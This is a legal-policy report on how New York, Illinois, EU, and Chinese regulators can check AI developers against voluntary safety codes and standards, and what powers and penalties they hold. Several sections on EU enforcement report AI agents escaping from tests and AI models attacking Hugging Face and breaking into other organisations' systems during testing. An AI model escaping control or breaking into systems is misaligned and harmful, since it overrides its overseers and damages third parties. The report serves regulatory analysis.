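New York could bring almost the same case over a release on or after 1 January 2027, if the developer built, offered or ran the model at least partly in the state. A second violation could cost the developer $3 million. The developer must also file a statement of its ownership and contacts before it operates there, but the statement does not cover safety, and the state could not use it to block the release of an untested model.

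In Illinois, more depends on the release date. A developer that released the model in 2027 would probably not yet have a duty to follow its framework, but it would already have to disclose how extensively outsiders had tested the model, and could not lie about it. From 2028 the full duty would apply, and the yearly auditor ought to notice the missing test, though that could be months after the model went on sale.

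## What may the European Union check against its voluntary code for general-purpose AI?

The European Commission may check whether a developer meets its duties under the AI Act, and it may use the EU's code of practice to judge this. It cannot fine a company for breaching the code itself. The code still matters because a company that signs it has told the Commission in advance how it intends to obey the law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test a model itself and press the developer to take it off the European market. None of the three American framework laws gives state officials these powers.

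### Two articles of law, three chapters of code

Article 53 of the AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the documents a provider should have ready: technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

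Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

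The code's chapters follow the same division. According to the European Commission (2025), any provider can use the transparency and copyright chapters to demonstrate compliance with Article 53, while the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that Article 55 covers.

Under Article 55, a provider that does not use the code can follow a European harmonised standard once one exists, or "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. A signatory that followed every step of the code could therefore still breach the Act, though the Commission would find this awkward to argue after endorsing the code.

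### Why breaching the code is not an offence

According to *Article 101*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, fails to take a measure the Commission has requested, or withholds access to a model. Departing from the code is not one of these grounds, so officials must show that a missed step breached a duty in the Act. If a signatory skipped one of the code's security measures, for example, they would have to show that the model was inadequately protected without it.

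A missed step still makes the case against a signatory easier. The signatory chose the code as its proof of compliance, so if it departs from the code, it needs other proof, which it may not have ready. The departure may also help show negligence, because the company knew what the code recommended and had agreed to do it.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company made in the code. Article 101 does not specify whether these should raise or lower the amount. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treated them as a possible reason for leniency, though a company that had ignored its commitments would be unlikely to receive it. The Commission also promised in the guidelines that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they follow the code. Officials can therefore plan their checks around the voluntary code, but they can punish companies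 only under the Act.

### Requests for information

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Much like the FTC after the Morton Salt case, the Commission does not have to suspect a violation first. The Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Commission, can also ask it to request information. Article 91 does not mention the code, but the Commission can demand a signatory's safety framework and test reports because the company relies on them to show compliance.

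Each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what is wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may talk to the company before sending one. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. A company's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for their mistakes.

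The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Companies must still answer requests about models, because Article 91 provides that the company "shall supply the information requested" and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. In practice, the Commission would send another request before fining a company for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The word "simple" could mislead because, in EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. Mondaq describes a similar rule for some requests about AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots.

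### Testing the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model in two situations: when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, and when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Its demand for access must give reasons and a deadline.

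The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, allows evaluators to ask for access to the source code, the model's weights, the servers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. They can ask for as much access as the provider gives its own employees. The provider must remove technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the evaluators do.

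British and American government testers get some of this access only if companies consent, whereas the Commission can fine a company that refuses a lawful demand.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert can keep the material secure. The provider can object to an expert it thinks is not independent.

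Article 92 does not allow officials to search the developer's offices. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. An inspector could visit a developer about its chatbot but not about the underlying model. That boundary may be hard to keep, since the same staff often work on both.

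### Changes, withdrawal and emergency orders

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which requires companies outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It can ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic harm. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses any of these requests.

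The clause on complying with the Act omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. To make a developer correct a safety failure, officials must therefore usually either evaluate the model first or restrict it without an evaluation. They can still fine the company for the failure.

Providers have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble) reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These include a chance to be heard before a decision, unless the matter is too urgent. A provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer voluntary commitments to reduce a risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter, then reopen the proceedings if the company breaks them.

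The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the Act must appear on first examination to have been infringed. This is the Commission's fastest power and probably the easiest to challenge, because interim orders do not appear in Articles 91 to 93 or 101. A company could argue that an implementing regulation may only fill in the details of a law. The Commission could reply that an interim order is an early use of its power to restrict models.

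### Fines and the right to reply

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file under confidentiality terms.

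The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information restarts the five-year period, but the total time generally cannot exceed ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### Signing, half-signing and refusing

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code and Meta did not. xAI signed only the safety chapter. All these companies have the same duties for the same kinds of model, but they prove compliance differently.

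| | Documentation and copyright (Article 53) | Safety and security (Article 55) | What officials would compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Can rely on the code | Can rely on the code | Its conduct with the code |
| Signed only the safety chapter | Must show its own adequate methods | Can rely on the code | Its safety work with the code, and the rest with the Act |
| Refused to sign | Must show its own adequate methods | Must show its own adequate methods | Its methods with the Act |

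The last row simplifies what happens in practice. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company outside the code could compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". A company that refused to sign may therefore still end up explaining why its measures differ from the code's.

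Meta complained in 2025 that the code went far beyond the Act. If the Commission rejected an alternative way of complying only because it differed from the code, the company would have a good ground for appeal, since the Act's test is whether the alternative is adequate. But according to the guidelines, companies that have not signed the code may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

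### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives that date, and Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right for the first letters. It probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, published that weekend. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions the post.

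One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Companies have until August 2027 to publish this summary for models released before 2 August 2025.

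The Commission has not named the recipients. But Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Officials asked how many times agents had escaped from tests and which incidents had happened in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents, she said, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, despite the legal duty to report.

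The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a finding against either company. Proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

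Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told her that, with so few people, the office should concentrate on the companies with the most capable models. The August requests covered a wider range of companies, though a letter about a missing training summary takes far less effort than an evaluation.

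### Does the Act reach a company's internal tests?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time, as were Anthropic models that broke into three organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service by its developer.

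The text supports him well. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A recital quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep Dive into the AI Act* (2024) also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before their release.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This is a good reason to want such a rule, but it is weaker as a reading of the Act, because most of the duties depend on whether a company has put a model on the market, and an attack on a European customer does not do that.

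The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The recital on prototypes says that a provider must comply once it releases the model. If OpenAI or Anthropic later sold one of the models involved, officials could ask how the company had tested it and what it learned from the escape. Under Article 92, officials may raise internal testing with a provider before they demand access.

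A model used only inside the company may still fall under the Act. If a provider builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the Act can treat the model as being on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal uses, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's case is therefore strongest for a model that the company sold or put to work, and weakest for an experimental model that it only tested.

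The attack on Hugging Face took place in mid-July, before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. OpenAI could therefore object that a fine for what it did in July would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid much of that dispute by concentrating on failures that continued after 2 August, such as an incomplete report or a risk assessment that the company never corrected.

### From a loose measure to a checklist

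Even where the Act clearly applies, parts of the code are too general for an official to check. Under Commitment 8, signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, works out what this should mean in practice.

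The report focuses on Measure 8.1, which requires a company to allocate four responsibilities. Roughly, these are supervising how risks are handled (risk oversight), managing the risks (risk ownership), helping and keeping watch (support and monitoring), and checking independently that the arrangements work (assurance).

It applies the usual methods of EU legal interpretation, looking first at the ordinary meaning of the words, then at the surrounding text and related law, and then at the purpose. It also considers proportionality, which should keep the demands reasonable for the company and the risk. It then compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the conclusions into priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

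Another part of the code, Measure 1.1, helps an official most because it requires a signatory to describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibilities. An official can therefore request the framework, look for the four responsibilities, and ask for the name of the person who holds each one and for records of what that person did. If the same manager owns a risk and checks the work on it, the official can ask about that overlap.

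A healthy risk culture is harder to check, and the report offers no comparable checklist for it. The checklist for Measure 8.1 is not binding either. Like an American interpretive rule, it adds nothing to companies' legal duties, and a company could show that it had allocated the work sensibly in another way. But officials with little time may treat each unticked box as a failure, and may pass a company that has neat job titles but weak safety work.

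### The untested model

If the developer in the test case sells its untested model in the EU and used more than 10^25 operations to train it, the AI Office's questions in August about outside evaluators would have raised the subject directly. The Office could also learn of the omission through its whistleblower tool, or through a complaint from a business that had built a product on the model.

The AI Act does not require outside experts to test very capable models, though Virkkunen said in Lisbon that it does. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify that outsiders must do it, and a recital accepts internal or independent testing. The commitment to use outsiders is in the code.

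If the developer had signed the safety chapter, officials would ask whether either of the code's exceptions applied (a comparably safe model, or no available qualified evaluator). If neither did, the developer would have departed from the code, which also commits signatories to carry out their own safety frameworks. It would then have to show that its internal tests satisfied Article 55 by themselves. If those tests were thorough, the Commission might have no infringement to fine.

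A developer that had refused to sign would bear that burden from the start. Its broken promise would be weaker evidence, since it never offered the code as proof of compliance, but officials could still ask why it once thought an outside test necessary. If the model fell below the systemic-risk threshold, only Article 53 would apply, and skipping the test would probably not breach the Act.

Unlike California, the Commission could also arrange the missing test itself. If the developer's records did not show whether it had complied, the AI Office could consult the AI Board, demand the weights and appoint an outside expert. If the developer had falsely told officials that an outsider had already tested the model, the Commission could fine it for the false answer without proving that the model was unsafe. If the developer's yearly revenue were €2 billion, the fine could reach €60 million.

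Officials would need stronger grounds to stop sales. The broken promise alone would probably not make a withdrawal "necessary and appropriate", and an emergency order would require both an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. If the evaluation found a serious danger, officials could ask the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and could fine it if it refused.

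## Can a voluntary standard decide whether an AI product may be sold in Europe?

A company can sell an AI product in the EU without following any voluntary standard, as long as it can prove another way that the product meets the AI Act. For some products, though, following the standard determines whether the company may approve its own work or must go to an outside body. It also affects who has to prove what if officials object. These rules cover high-risk AI systems, mainly those for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and those that keep a regulated product such as a lift or a toy safe. The rules do not apply yet because EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, partly due to delays in the standards.

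### From a general rule to a CE mark

In European product law, legislators set binding requirements in general terms, and standards bodies supply the detail in voluntary standards. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, give two examples: people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and its data must have "appropriate statistical properties". Engineers cannot tell from these phrases what to measure.

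No public authority approves a high-risk AI system before it goes on sale (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*). Instead, the seller completes a procedure called conformity assessment, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which makers of toys and kettles also use to declare that their products meet EU law.

Suppose a software firm in Lyon uses another company's language model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for recruiters. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, leaving the final decision to a recruiter would not change the tool's classification. The Act exempts some listed tools that do only minor or preparatory work, but never those that profile people, as this one does.

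The Lyon firm must manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, document the design, make the tool keep logs, give recruiters a way to overrule it, and make it accurate and secure. The firm also needs written procedures for design, testing and monitoring, known as a quality management system. The duty to check for bias doesn't specify which groups of applicants to compare or how large a difference between them to tolerate. A standard could set the method, but without one the firm has to choose a method and defend it.

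Some of the evidence belongs to the language model's developer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will provide.

The firm then checks its own procedures and documentation against the Act, signs the declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database. It must keep the paperwork for ten years. Recruiters can start using the tool before any outsider has examined it.

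The Act lets makers of hiring tools assess themselves whether or not they follow a standard. Makers of some other products may have to use a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to assess products. (That method failed badly when a German certifier kept approving a French maker of breast implants filled with industrial silicone.)

| Product | Company followed harmonised standards for every AI requirement | Company did not, or the standards do not exist |
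|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | Company assesses itself | Company assesses itself |
| Emotion-recognition system | Company may assess itself | Notified body must assess it |
| Toy with an AI safety component | Company may assess itself if toy law allows | Notified body must assess it |

For toys and similar products, the amended Act lets the maker assess its own product "only if it has also applied harmonised standards" or an official substitute covering all the AI requirements. A company that wants to avoid the cost and delay of assessment by a notified body therefore has a strong reason to follow a standard that the law calls voluntary.

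### What the presumption is worth

The AI standards come from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. Their approval alone gives a standard no special legal effect. Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that they could in theory adopt standards that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". According to the European Commission, a standard gains legal effect once the Commission has checked it against the AI Act and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Anyone who follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

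An official who doubts a product that follows the standard must find evidence that the product still fails a requirement. Under Article 79 of the Act, an authority can also give "shortcomings in the harmonised standards" as a reason for acting against a product, and the Commission can then withdraw the standard's citation. Article 82 lets an authority act against a product that complies with the Act but endangers people.

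If the Lyon firm ignores the standard, it bears the burden of proof. Its technical documentation must describe in detail how it met each requirement, and it must demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. The authority still has to justify any order against the firm and, except in urgent cases, hear the firm first. But if the firm's explanation is inadequate, the authority can object on that ground, without proving that the tool treated anyone unfairly.

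A presumption of conformity is reliable only if the underlying standard is sound, and standards on discrimination are hard to write. Pouget and Zuhdi describe how makers of established products rate each hazard by its likelihood and its severity, which ranges from no injury to minor injury to permanent impairment or death. That scale has no obvious place for the harm done when a tool rejects an applicant because of her age.

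### Two rulings on standards that nobody has to follow

The EU's Court of Justice has twice had to rule on the legal status of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, which swells when it reacts with air and water. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret it.

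The court answered that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it and compliance is optional. The judges relied on the Commission's control of the process, from the original request to the citation. But they held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts in deciding whether the stone met the contract. An employer that buys the Lyon firm's tool could therefore sue over its quality even if the firm had followed every applicable standard.

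In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal, reasoning that people must be able to read rules that form part of EU law. It also observed that the cost and paperwork can make it difficult or even impossible to prove compliance without the standard. The ruling covers requests for documents and does not oblige the Commission to put every standard online. But a rejected job applicant who wants to read a cited AI standard now has a good legal argument for a free copy.

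The rulings leave standards formally voluntary but treat them as law for the purposes of interpretation and access, so who writes them matters more. In correspondence published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission describes a complainant's questions about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the range of experts on their AI committee.

### What inspectors may demand and order

Market-surveillance authorities are the national officials who check products on sale. Once the high-risk rules apply, these officials can demand the Lyon firm's documentation and the data it used to train and test the tool. They can also inspect the firm's offices without warning, or buy the tool under a false identity and take it apart to see how it works.

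Officials can demand source code only if they need it to judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the firm's data and documents have proved insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets, but officials can meet them more easily if the firm keeps poor records.

An authority that finds the tool both risky and non-compliant can order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall covers copies that customers already have and, for software, can include disabling them. If the firm does nothing, the authority can ban the tool in its own country and notify the other member states. If a high-risk product has no CE mark or declaration of conformity, officials can also set a deadline for fixing this and, if the fault remains, stop sales without proving that the product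 is dangerous. The maximum fine is the same as for general-purpose models, with lower limits for smaller companies.

An equality body investigating age discrimination could also get the firm's documents, but the July amendment makes it ask the market-surveillance authority for them.

The AI Office replaces the national authorities when the same company or corporate group makes both the tool and the general-purpose model it is built on. The European Parliament and Council gave the Office power to inspect such tools. Its officials may enter offices, question staff, copy records and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs them. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check whether the search is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary. A company that defies an inspection decision risks periodic payments of up to 5 percent of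 its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

### When the standards are late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 they took an exceptional step to speed up the work. A draft that does well in public consultation can now skip the final vote, and the comments it received are held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies may therefore have to use standards with faults the committee already knows about.

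The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the 2025 draft as turning Article 17's general duty on quality management into controls that a company can carry out and an auditor can check.

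The scope of a presumption based on EN 18286 is open to argument. In its revised request for standards, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the product itself, a range that does not include Article 17. The July amendment supports a broader reading because it refers to a presumption for a wider set of duties that includes Article 17. On either reading, the Lyon firm could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still have to prove by other means that its tool is accurate and fair.

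The remaining standards are unfinished. The draft on risk management, for example, went out for comment only in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from the joint committee and 35 in development.

Lawmakers responded by postponing the rules. The rules for listed uses such as hiring, due to start on 2 August 2026, will now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the amendment's preamble, lawmakers explain that delayed standards and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

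The delay was reasonable for small firms, which would otherwise have had to guess what "appropriate" data meant while officials in 27 countries guessed separately. It also means job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, though ordinary discrimination and data protection law still covers them. The Commission had first proposed that the rules start once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead, so the standards bodies can no longer delay the law by working slowly.

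Products that reach the market before the new dates get a further exemption. If the Lyon firm lawfully sells its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Software firms change their products often, so many will lose the exemption quickly. But it gives them a reason to release early and to describe later changes as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

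As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications, its own technical rules that give the same presumption as a harmonised standard. It may do this if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss their deadline or produce standards that neglect fundamental rights, provided it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. A company that departs from a common specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, so the Commission could probably justify using this power. But the amendment's preamble lists common specifications among the measures that were late, and the Commission would need much of the same scarce expertise to write them.

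### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many AI companies hold a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 management standard, but that certificate alone does not allow a company to attach a CE mark. The Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal, so following it does not create a legal presumption that a product meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Those requirements apply to each product, whereas the standard covers how a company manages AI. A certified company could still sell a biased tool. The firm that issued the certificate also need not be a notified body, so its audit cannot replace an assessment that the Act requires.

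The certificate can still save work. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) explains that companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 can use a mapping between their existing system and the Act's duties. The same records may serve as evidence for both.

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the emotion-recognition software from an interactive art installation and assessed it with a voluntary checklist from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The original version failed on fairness because its data contained too little information about people's race and age. After they changed the data and improved the model, the software met the checklist's criteria for reliability and fairness, two of its six areas. Testing the software also exposed problems that a review of documents could have missed.

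They nevertheless concluded that such a catalogue cannot replace harmonised standards. Although the checklist improved the software, it would not have made it legal to sell. Emotion recognition is on the Act's list of biometric uses, so from December 2027 a company selling such a system would need a notified body unless it had followed harmonised standards or common specifications for every requirement.

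### The untested model

Suppose the developer in the test case uses its untested model to build a hiring tool and first sells the tool in the EU after 2 December 2027. It promised outside testing, but the Act lets it assess a hiring tool itself, so the broken promise alone does not breach the high-risk rules. The developer must still show that its staff tested the tool for hiring. Its usual tests of the model, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon, would not reveal whether the tool marks down older applicants. If the developer skipped the hiring tests, the AI Office could order it to withdraw the tool.

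If the developer sold emotion-recognition software instead, the lack of an outside check would usually be illegal in itself, because the software would need assessment by a notified body unless the developer had followed standards that mostly do not exist yet. When the same company makes the model and the product, the Commission is responsible for that assessment and must give the work to a notified body. That body would examine the software's accuracy, fairness and security for its intended use, but would not necessarily run the broader tests that the developer had promised for the model.

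The model on its own needs neither a conformity assessment nor a CE mark before sale. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. The developer must therefore have proof of conformity ready before it sells the hiring tool, but it can release the model and wait for the Commission to ask questions. An order against the tool would leave the model on sale to everyone else.

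## How do China, South Korea and Japan check companies against standards they call voluntary?

Of the three countries, only China routinely tests AI services for the things its voluntary standard covers. A Chinese company can legally depart from the standard, but it must submit most public chatbots to a government review that checks many of the same things. South Korean officials can enter a developer's offices if they suspect a breach of the country's AI act, but ignoring a voluntary standard is not a breach. The government has also put off fines until at least January 2027. Japan's AI act lets the government investigate and give advice but contains no penalties.

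### When a recommended standard binds

The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2017) reserves mandatory national standards, marked GB, for matters such as health, safety and national security. Companies may not make, sell, import or provide anything that does not meet them. This ban does not apply to recommended standards such as GB/T 45654, which covers generative AI.

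A company can still bind itself to a recommended standard by adopting it in a contract or by announcing that it follows the standard. Article 27 of the Standardization Law requires companies to publish the names and numbers of the standards they use, including recommended ones and any they wrote themselves. Their products and services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards. A chatbot company that publicly says it follows GB/T 45654 is therefore legally required to reach the standard's pass marks, much as a Californian developer must follow the framework it publishes.

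The penalty is weaker than California's. Under Article 36, a company that falls short of a standard it announced faces civil liability, so a customer could sue. The administrative and criminal penalties in Article 37 cover only mandatory standards, so officials would need another law, such as the ban on false advertising, to fine the company.

Article 32 of China's Standardization Law requires standards officials to "supervise and inspect implementation of standards" and does not limit this to mandatory standards. No American statute gives officials that task for NIST's framework. But the Chinese law does not itself let officials enter premises or demand records, so for AI they rely on a separate regulation.

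### A filing that works like a licence

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) bind anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Article 19 lets officials inspect providers without first suspecting a violation. During an inspection, the provider must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, and must give technical help.

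A filing sounds like a notification. The rules on algorithms, which Article 17 relies on, even allow a company to file up to ten working days after its service starts. The procedure for large language models is much stricter, as the Guangzhou city government's filing guide shows:

1. The company reports to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and receives a form.
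2. It assesses its own model, writes a safety report and prepares test accounts.
3. Provincial officials review the papers and test the model. If it fails, the company must change the papers or the model and submit again.
4. National officials repeat the review and the technical evaluation. If the model passes, they issue a filing number and publish it.

The company must also hand over its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. All three appear in GB/T 45654, which describes a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a set of at least 2,000 questions. Officials receive one test account with the company's extra content filters and another without them. The standard's pass mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, which officials could measure only through the unfiltered account.

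The guide does not cite GB/T 45654, so the link rests partly on this overlap. The standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), explicitly told providers to assess themselves by its methods when they filed and to submit the report. A provider that failed an item could prove that another measure was just as safe, or describe its plan for meeting the requirement later. The assessment methods in GB/T 45654 (2025) allow neither option, and a provider either complies with an item or does not, apart from a few optional items.

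A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app and does not need to submit a safety report. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and provincial officials had registered 435 apps or functions, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

### What it takes to pass

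An appendix to GB/T 45654 sets out these tests:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of each type | 98 percent acceptable |
| Model output, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
| Model output, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
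| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5 percent |

The test in the last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a chatbot cannot stay silent about politics.

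The sample size matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose that 88 percent of a service's answers are acceptable, so it should fail a test that requires 90 percent. In a random sample of 1,000 answers, the expected number of acceptable answers is 880, and the standard deviation (the typical size of a chance variation) is the square root of 1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10. To pass, the service needs at least 900 acceptable answers, almost two standard deviations above its average, which happens about 2.7 percent of the time.

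With a sample of 100, the service needs 90 acceptable answers and can expect 88. The standard deviation is now about 3, so the service passes by luck about 33 percent of the time. Small samples are also unfair to good services. A service whose true rate is 92 percent would fail about 18 percent of the time with 100 answers, but only about 1 percent with 1,000.

The 90 percent mark is in the main text of the standard, but the sample sizes are in an appendix marked "for Reference". A company that used only 100 questions could therefore argue that it had met the requirement. It could also repeat the test, since the appendix does not limit the number of attempts. If the 88 percent service drew ten fresh samples of 1,000 answers and reported only the best, it would have about a 24 percent chance of passing.

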